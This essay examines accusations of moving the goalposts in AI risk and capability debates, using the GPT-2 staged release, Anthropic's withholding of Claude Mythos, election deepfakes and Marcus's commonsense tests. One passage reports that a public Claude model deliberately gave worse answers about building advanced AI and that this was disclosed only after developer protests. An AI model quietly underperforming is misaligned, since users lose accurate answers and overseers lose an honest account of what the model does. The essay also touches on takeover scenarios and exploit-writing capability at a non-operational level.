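# Accusations of Moving the Goalposts in the Debate over AI Risk and AI Capability

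## What it means to accuse someone of moving the goalposts, and how to check it

Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion or the date of a claim after the result is known, without admitting that the earlier claim failed. The phrase comes from ball games, where a defender who moved the posts during play could turn the other team's goals into misses. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), a goalpost is any stated criterion or date that people can use to judge whether a claim was right, such as a test score or a year by which something is predicted to happen.

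Risk advocates and capability skeptics accuse each other of moving the goalposts. Risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that policy should act on this now. Capability skeptics argue that AI systems lack abilities such as reasoning, understanding or agency, or will not have them soon. The quarrel goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its text-writing program GPT-2 because it feared the program would be used to deceive people. It grew bitter in the autumn of 2026, as 2027 approached, the year in the title of the widely read AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*.

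### The two accusations

Critics accuse risk advocates of always placing the danger slightly beyond current AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, makes this charge in Techdirt's *2024*, a year-end review of what she calls the AI panic. She quotes a venture capitalist who says of the danger line, "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today." She also lists proposals to ban or restrict AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and points out that the lowest limit would have outlawed Llama 2, a model already in public use.

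Other critics object to the dates predicted for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, complains that people at AI risk conferences place AGI at the end of "an arbitrary six-to-ten-year timeline". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, worries about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives.

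The harshest version comes from Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting. His *The Doom Franchise* (2026) calls the risk advocates around him a "millenarian death cult" and compares them with Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Recht says such forecasters ask the public to count their hits and overlook their misses. He also calls scenarios like *AI 2027* design documents because they repeat what AI companies plan to build with trillions of dollars. In his view, a hit therefore shows the companies' spending power and not the forecaster's insight. That may well explain why some forecasts come true, but it gives forecasters no credit for hits while still counting misses against them. And if well-funded plans tend to succeed, a summary of those plans is still a decent guide to what is coming.

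Skeptics have been accused just as angrily. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in October 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, alleges that with each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models Pinker, a psychologist, thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Alexander cites statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. He says Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, which later models could do. He also quotes Pinker as saying in 2023, after listing a chatbot's blunders, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

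Both complaints are about a threshold that moves up as AI models improve. In one, it is the level at which AI is said to become dangerous, which is always just above the current models, and in the other it is the most AI is said to be capable of, which is always exactly what the current models can do.

Alexander, though, calls Pinker "stubborn", which is a different fault from moving the goalposts. A stubborn person repeats a claim that the evidence now contradicts, while someone who moves the goalposts replaces the claim without acknowledging the change. It also matters which claim the evidence contradicts. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, to which Alexander was replying, Pinker (2026) argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A model that correctly adds two and one refutes the 2022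 guess but not this argument.

Both sides also question each other's motives. The technologist Louis Rosenberg describes doubt about AI as denial, the first stage of grief, in people who fear losing their mental supremacy to machines, and the essay *Why smart people make weak arguments* attributes the hostility of intellectuals to a threat to their income and status. Weiss-Blatt emphasizes the billionaires who fund risk advocacy. Some of this may be true, but it doesn't help us decide whether a goalpost moved, because people can keep or drop a criterion whether their motives are good or bad.

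### Skeptics who doubt different things

The word "skeptic" covers people who disagree with one another. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided people in the debate into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley, who calls himself a skeptic, responded in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* by dividing skeptics into eight groups, with a separate category for Marcus, who fits into several. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that more data and computing power alone will produce AGI, though many of them expect progress by other routes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is powerful and useful but reject talk of doom. Only one group, around the journalist Ed Zitron, comes close to Newton's description of people who think AI is fake and bad.

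The most useful division for judging accusations is a simpler one, between views about direction and views about speed and scale. It comes from the philosopher Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). Williams begins with what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which consists of three expectations: that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this loop will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world soon after. He says each expectation combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale.

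Williams calls people who doubt only the speed and scale responsible sceptics. They expect slower self-improvement, more uneven abilities and a more gradual effect on the world. They accept what present systems can do, do not confidently predict that progress will stall, and do not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines cannot copy. Williams leans towards this position himself but concedes that none of the arguments for it is decisive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the superintelligence perspective may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

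People on the far side of his line dispute what AI does now. Salvaggio calls the machine "hopelessly stupid". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term names a coherent set of technologies. She argues that programs that fold proteins, play chess or translate are separate and purpose-built, and that a common label creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Alexander's letter contains a reply to this, although he addressed it to Pinker. He writes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without training aimed at those skills. Bender's description is right for the protein folder and the chess engine, but it fits large language models, which most of the quarrel concerns, much less well.

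If a skeptic said AI could not do something, a new ability to do it refutes the claim. If the skeptic said it would take fifteen years, early arrival counts only against the predicted date. One person can make both kinds of claim. Williams lists Pinker among the responsible skeptics, while Alexander, weeks earlier, had charged him with underrating AI at every stage. Both can be right if they are describing different statements by Pinker, which is a reason to classify each statement separately instead of classifying the person.

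### The AI effect

People often suspect skeptics of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the classic case. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, files this one under AGI. Many people at the time saw chess in roughly that way, believing that a machine would have to think to beat the champion.

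In 1968, the optimists' deadline for a computer to beat the world chess champion, the best programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, twenty-nine years later, in 1997. Observers could see that it won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and many concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had supposed. The doubters thus gave the test less weight after a machine had passed it.

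It is harder to say whether the doubters did anything wrong. Alexander offered three readings in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), in a passage that the blog Rad Geek People's Daily quotes and disputes. The first is that a single advance, examined closely, looks like a mere trick. The second is that many advances taken together look like "culpable moving of goalposts". The third, which he suspects is correct, is that intelligence really does consist of unintelligent parts, so any ability will look like mere search or pattern matching once people understand it. If he is right, "it is only search" was never an argument against Deep Blue's intelligence, since something equally dull might lie behind Kasparov's play.

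### When a criterion may change

Changing the criterion is sometimes fair. The most common defence is that the test proved a poor measure. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. According to Bender, researchers treated the size of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the variety of SuperGLUE, a set of language exercises, as stand-ins for generality, then announced general "visual understanding" and "natural language understanding" without support. Critics who said so before machines mastered SuperGLUE had no position to abandon afterwards. Someone who notices the flaw only once machines have passed the test may still be right about it, but has to explain why they trusted the test before.

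The same defence applies to claims about how a machine gets its answers. After an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science of AI "reasoning" as far from settled. Skeptics who had said that such systems could not solve such problems were wrong, but the result did not yet refute those who had said that the systems solve problems without reasoning. Those skeptics should still say what would change their minds.

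A forecast may also have been conditional. Simon and Newell made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. The rules did not, so the exception does not excuse their missed forecast. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecast AI able to match a laboratory's own researchers in 2027 "on our current path", as Alex Wennerberg (2026) puts it in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. If governments force a slowdown, that forecast no longer applies and should not be counted as wrong. A condition counts only if it was stated from the start, because people can add one later to excuse almost any missed date.

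People should change their positions when they see new evidence, and they aren't moving the goalposts if they say what they got wrong. Benjamin Todd and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both did this. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and wrote down what current trends implied for the end of 2026. In October 2026 he reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that progress had been faster than he projected. Aaronson admits in *On being wrong about AI* that he failed to foresee generative AI, even though he had wondered in 2014 why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet.

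*Summits and Goalposts* suggests that outsiders can tell a fair change from an evasion using the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who separated progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. Ptolemy's followers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding circles to the orbits of the planets. Each addition fitted the known data but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. By the same standard, a critic who responds to AI passing a test with a new theory and a harder test is making a fair change, while one who only adds reasons why the result does not count is evading.

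The essay also explains why honest people so often find their old criteria inadequate. It compares AI to a contrast dye, which makes missing things visible. One student had close friends whom she knew only through text. Thinking about AI companions made her realise she had always assumed that she and a friend would meet if one of them came near the other's town. Nobody had listed that as part of friendship before a machine came close to offering the rest. Similarly, many people thought understanding consisted mainly of knowing common-sense facts until language models topped CommonSenseQA, which tests that knowledge.

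A weakness of Lakatos's distinction is that it may be impossible to apply when a repair is first proposed. After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. The two explanations looked equally good when they were proposed, but Vulcan did not exist, and a new theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Similarly, a harder test can be a sincere attempt to measure something or a way of putting off defeat, and it may take years to find out which. The new test also doesn't settle whether the old claim failed, which still needs to be stated explicitly.

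### Four questions

These considerations reduce to four questions, which apply in the same way to a warning and to a doubt:

1. What did the person claim, with what criterion and what date?
2. What happened?
3. Did the person announce the change and explain it?
4. Does the new criterion follow from reasons the person gave before the result?

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of the next year, meaning 2027. Marcus says that the 2025 date passed unmet and that Musk quietly pushed it back. On the third question the charge holds, since the new statement, as Marcus quotes it, doesn't mention the old one. But the criterion also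 changed, from "smarter than any one human" to "anything digital", which leaves out physical work. Musk had hedged in 2024 with "my guess" and "probably", which makes the miss less serious but doesn't explain why he made the same forecast two years later with a new date.

More accusations fail on the first question than one might expect, because many claims have no usable goalpost. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The claim would be refuted if either company built such a system, but it has no date, so a year without superintelligence can't confirm it. An undated warning of doom has the opposite problem, because a year without disaster doesn't refute it. *On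 January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* does set a date, but whether it turns out to be right will depend heavily on the definition of AGI. Today's best systems, as the policy researcher Helen Toner observes, have passed some people's definitions while falling well short of others'.

Accusers also misread dates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with *AI 2027*'s account of the extermination of humanity, then says that 2027, the authors' "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A modal year is the single most likely year, but it can be far from certain. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. A reader who thought *AI 2027* predicted human extinction in 2027 would later wrongly accuse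 its authors of missing that date.

### Joining one person's claim to another's retreat

The easiest way to make it look as if someone moved the goalposts is to combine one person's claim with another person's retreat. Weiss-Blatt's list of computation limits could be misread in this way. The Center for AI Safety proposed a limit of 10²³ FLOP for openly released models, Connor Leahy of Conjecture proposed a general cap at 10²⁴, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation from 10²⁵. The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, but each comes from a different proposer, and nothing in the list shows any of them raising their own limit after models had passed it.

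Weiss-Blatt also says that all these proposals predicted doom above the compute threshold, but a legal limit need not be a forecast. One plan she quotes, from the firm Gladstone AI, treats the models concerned as "dangerous until proven safe", which assigns a burden of proof. Her complaint is still partly valid, because anyone who wanted to ban models above 10²³ FLOP thought serious harm from them likely enough to justify a ban, and the uneventful release of such models is evidence against that judgment.

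Some writers answer warnings about AI by citing failed predictions from other fields. The magazine Reason (2023) responded to that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training by citing failed predictions of mass animal extinction and the end of oil. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, answers the extinction warnings of Anthropic researchers with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. Williams makes a related, respectable argument that extraordinary predictions usually fail, so one should be doubtful of the next one before looking at the specific evidence. That argument cannot show that an Anthropic researcher has gone back on anything, because other people made the failed predictions.

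Skeptics get the same treatment. The news site Mind Matters (2026) objected that Rosenberg, in his account of denial, attributes phrases such as "AI scaling has hit the wall" to pundits without naming one. Readers can't hold a pundit to a criterion without knowing who the pundit is. Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* instead goes through one named skeptic's statements in turn. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Luu compares that with Meta's revenue, which rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. The comparison counts against Zitron on a question of business, but it has no bearing on Mitchell's doubts about scaling.

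### A date that recedes without inconsistency

A forecast date can keep receding, like the one Salvaggio complains is always six to ten years off, without the forecaster contradicting themselves or changing any criterion. Suppose a forecaster says every January that an event has a 20% chance of happening in the coming year. The chance of getting through n years without the event is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, so the forecaster's median date is about three years away. If the year passes without the event, the forecaster says 20% again, and the median is still about three years away. The most likely year is always the one about to start, because the chance is 20% for the coming year, 16% for the year after and 12.8% for the next.

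The quiet years still count as evidence against the forecaster. Suppose a rival says 2% every January. Five uneventful years had a probability of 0.8⁵, about 0.33, according to the forecaster, and 0.98⁵, about 0.90, according to the rival. The ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, about 2.8 to 1 in the rival's favour.

| Uneventful years | Probability if 20% a year is right | Probability if 2% a year is right | Evidence for the rival |
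|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 7.6 to 1 |

An observer who at first found the two equally credible, and so put the yearly chance at 11%, should lower that to about 7% after five quiet years. Saying 20% for a sixth time is consistent with the earlier forecasts, but the forecaster should lower the estimate too, unless they were certain of it from the start or have new evidence that the danger has grown.

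Real warnings seldom assume the same chance every year. Many risk advocates tie the danger to systems more capable than today's, which would make the quiet years before such systems exist weak evidence against their warnings. The strength of the evidence also depends on the probability forecast. Wennerberg quotes two warnings from 2026. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade. One quiet year would favor someone who thinks either event impossible over Shlegeris's estimate by 1.25 to 1. Ten quiet years would favor that person over a 10% forecast by only about 1.1 to 1.

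## OpenAI withholds GPT-2: the warning about machine-written deception

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more. GPT-2 is a language model. It learned to predict the next word in a text by training on 8 million web pages, and it writes by making that prediction again and again. A model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

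In one demonstration, the researchers typed two sentences about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds the valley with his companions. It also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), acknowledges that the researchers usually needed a few tries to get a good passage. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and fewer were on technical subjects. The model also sometimes described fires burning under water.

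GPT-2 also broke records on tests it had not been specially trained for. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. Gary Marcus went on to test whether GPT-2 understood anything it wrote, but the answer made little difference to OpenAI's warning, because a fake news article works if its readers believe it.

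### What OpenAI held back, and how sure it was

OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

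OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could build the same thing, said it hoped to give the field time to talk, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. Its list of misuses began with "We can also imagine" and contained no dates or quantities. The list is a poor goalpost because, although it is specific about the kinds of harm, nobody can tell from it how much harm, or by when, would have proved OpenAI right.

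Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who recalled that withholding the model seemed important against misuse "but also a symbolic thing". Some people had told him not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. He and his colleagues also expected progress to speed up, and thought that researchers who did not practise caution now would be unready when it mattered. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who built AGI would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

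OpenAI was both forecasting what people would do with GPT-2 and rehearsing for stronger systems. If nobody misused GPT-2, the forecast would look bad, but that would not make the rehearsal a failure.

### Who called it "too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from headlines, not from OpenAI's announcement. The Independent's report the next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), attributed it to OpenAI, and Futurism linked to a Wired article titled "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still quoted the words as OpenAI's own.

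OpenAI shares the blame. The Next Web looked back at the episode that year and found that the company had sent selected journalists an advance email, half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Readers could easily mistake the general worry for a judgment about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's representatives said afterwards that they had not known the model to be dangerous but had been unsure that it was safe. David Luan, its vice president of engineering, had made a strong but conditional statement to Wired that someone with malicious intent might be able to produce "high quality fake news".

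Other researchers were scathing. In a post collected by Packt, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, joked that every new human might also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language mostly thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was an attempt to get headlines. The Gradient, an AI magazine, contradicted that assessment of the model in an open letter, which asked OpenAI to release GPT-2 because it was too important to hold back. Shevlane has a good explanation for the hostility: a new ability earns its inventors scientific credit and also creates the risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own invention sounds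 to its rivals as if it is boasting.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, pausing after each to see what people did with it, and meanwhile share the biggest ones with selected partners. It also listed what it would consider at each step, including how easily people could use the model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public. By these standards it released a model with 355 million parameters, on the ground that many others could already train one like it. (OpenAI had first counted 345 million for this model and 117 million for the smallest, which it later put at 124 million.)

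OpenAI released the next version, with 774 million parameters, in August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, two researchers working with Cornell University, had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In the post announcing the release, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

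OpenAI released the full model and its code on 5 November 2019 and gave several reasons for doing so (Synced, 2019). In another Cornell survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then, other organisations had released larger models of their own.

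But two findings supported the warning. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. The second finding was that OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The difference matters when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles are fakes and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine articles, so about five in six flags are wrong. At 99.9%, it flags nearly all the fakes and only about ten genuine articles.

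OpenAI did not move the goalposts by eventually releasing the model. It had said in February that it was unsure, it announced each step, and the reasons it gave in November were on the list it had published in May. The evidence behind the final step was thin, though. Nine months without known misuse of the smaller versions was some evidence about those versions, but weaker evidence about the full model, which only OpenAI and its partners had been able to use.

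### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and cofounded Anthropic. In June 2024 he revisited the warning in *Import AI 375*. Clark (2024) wrote that everything on the list of misuses had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and that the harm had been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. He thought they had entirely missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was the mass production of low-grade text by people who wanted to make money online.

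He thinks the timing was wrong because OpenAI's staff asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when very few organisations have OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT let anyone use a language model by typing into a box. He also thinks they did too few experiments. For example, they had tested whether people believed synthetic news, but had no evidence for the claim about impersonation.

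This is a nearly ideal answer to an accusation of moving the goalposts. Clark restates the old claim, says which part failed and explains why. He is even a little hard on himself when he writes that OpenAI had seen the misuses as "imminent", since nobody could have shown that from the announcement, which gave no dates. A less candid author could have used the missing dates to claim the warning had succeeded.

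Clark also doubts that the delay did any good. He suspects it made other researchers keener to build their own versions, to prove OpenAI wrong. And training such a model became cheaper too quickly for anyone to control it. By his figures, the cost fell two-hundredfold, from $100,000 in 2019 (double a public estimate) to $500 in 2024 (double his own estimate).

### Did mass-produced deception reach the voters?

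Elections are the hardest test of OpenAI's warning because propagandists have a strong motive to deceive and a deadline. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and by then anyone could use models far better than GPT-2.

Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections found few. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections together. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in Wired's worldwide database. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive anyone. For the other 39, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

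Both counts cover only fakes that people noticed, and a good machine-written comment or news story looks like any other. Deepfake videos are also generally easier to spot than the written deception OpenAI had warned about. Still, the studies show that the visible flood of fakes many people feared did not come in 2024.

The US midterm campaign of 2026 had much more AI material. Nieman Lab reported in November that, by one count, campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The 2024 figure was therefore at most about $62,000, so almost any serious use of AI would have produced a very large multiple. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican party. Some were plainly deceptive, such as a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, while others merely used AI images instead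 of stock footage. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

The influence campaigns that OpenAI described on 8 October 2026 fit the 2019 list more closely. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company had banned Russian and Iranian accounts that combined ChatGPT with older methods. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

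OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, since misleading articles, false identities and fake posts all appeared. It is less clear that it was right about misuse "at scale". A small office of human writers could have produced a hundred articles under seven names, and the Russian campaign worked at least partly because of its front organisation, which no language model supplied.

None of these figures measures an effect on voters. Spending measures how much campaigns wanted people to see, and a count of videos measures how much they made. The Cornell surveys of 2019 measured only whether readers found an article credible, and a reader can believe an article without changing their vote. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare how people who saw the material voted with how similar people who did not see it voted. The record so far supports a warning that AI would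 make deception cheaper and more common, but it neither shows that AI deception has decided an election nor proves that it has had no effect.

### GPT-2 as an argument against later warnings

Many people concluded that a laboratory had warned of danger and released the program anyway, and that nothing much had happened. Clark himself drew a similar lesson in 2024, citing the episode to explain why he had grown wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers or a worldwide halt to development, though he still wanted governments to monitor what AI could do.

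In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety that linked its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to an idea it now considered outdated, that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, objected publicly. In a post that Fortune (2025) quotes, he wrote that none of that caution had depended on expecting such a leap. He accused the company of rewriting its history so that anyone raising a concern would need overwhelming proof of imminent danger. He accepted that releasing GPT-2 immediately would probably have done no harm, but said this did not make it a responsible choice given what OpenAI knew then.

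The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which requires a sudden leap. Clark's remark about historical examples shows that AGI played a part in the rehearsal, but OpenAI was planning for step-by-step progress over several years. In this dispute, OpenAI was the side that replaced an old claim with a new one without saying so.

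Anthropic invited comparison with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both signed the GPT-2 announcement. This time the danger was hacking, because Anthropic had found that the model could discover vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker in, and write working programs to exploit them.

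| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | April 2026 |
| Feared misuse | Deceptive and abusive text in bulk | Break-ins through software flaws |
| Evidence at the time | Writing samples and language-test scores | Working attacks on real software |
| First users | Everyone for a small version; research partners for larger ones from May | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations, for defence |
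| Public release | November 2019, full model free to download | June 2026, with safeguards |

The comparison fails on the evidence. The Decoder describes a flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Mythos found a flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

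These are Anthropic's own results, but outsiders could check much of this, because the maintainers of public software can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos through a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only model ever to finish all 32. The developer Simon Willison called talk of a model too dangerous to release "a great way to build buzz", but said he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

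The delays also differed in what they allowed people to do. In both cases others were likely to catch up soon, and some feared in 2026 that freely downloadable models would approach Mythos's level within six months. But programmers can use those months to repair software flaws, and the repairs remain effective however many people later get the model. GPT-2's delay let OpenAI's partners study synthetic text, but they had no comparable way to protect readers from being deceived by it.

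Critics have a stronger case when they point to the companies' interests. Both companies judged their own product, and both gained publicity by calling it powerful. Anthropic also planned to charge its partners for Mythos once their free credits ran out. Amodei himself is the source for the length of the delay. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he was defending Anthropic against a charge of racing for superintelligence when he said it had held Mythos back for four months. By his account, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained the model by February, let a few partners use it, and opened it to the public in June once the safeguards were ready.

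Anthropic had said in April that it would develop safeguards first and make models of this class widely available afterwards, so the release in June was not a retreat like the one critics saw in 2019. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with limits on hacking and biology. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it also gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building advanced AI, and Anthropic made this restriction visible to users only after developers protested.

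It is therefore fair to cite GPT-2 as a reason to ask for evidence when a company says its model is dangerous, but not as a reason to ignore the evidence the company provides. If the repairs work and no wave of break-ins follows, somebody will probably call Mythos another false alarm. It will be hard to prove them wrong, because that would require showing that the break-ins would have happened without the repairs.

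A closer parallel to February 2019 may have come in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some of the debate is about whether to train such models at all. These employees know things the public does not, which is a reason to take them seriously. But outsiders cannot test models that only the companies have used, so for now they have about as much evidence as readers of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had.

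## Gary Marcus's test questions and the bets on scaling

Gary Marcus wanted to know whether GPT-2 understood any of the fluent text it produced, while OpenAI worried about what people would do with that text. He typed the beginning of a simple situation and let GPT-2 finish it. When he described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. It correctly gave Greek as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Athens, but gave Creole for someone from Mykonos, a Greek island.

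The examples come from *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay Marcus wrote for The Gradient in January 2020. Nativists, among whom he counts himself and Steven Pinker, think people are born with some mental machinery for handling language, objects, space and time, while empiricists think nearly all of it comes from experience. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, so Marcus treated it as a test of the empiricist view. He concluded that the view had failed "so far", and that this was "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

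Marcus thought the mistakes all happened because GPT-2 predicts words, which he argued is not the same as understanding. The program had learned that a number should follow "the total number is", but it had not kept track of the trophies. Marcus set no deadline for this diagnosis and did not say how many right answers, if any, would refute it.

### Two lists and three re-tests

OpenAI announced GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a second list of failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers, and in GPT-3's continuation he goes to court in his bathing suit.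 OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to the program, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the 157 tests for them, as they explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

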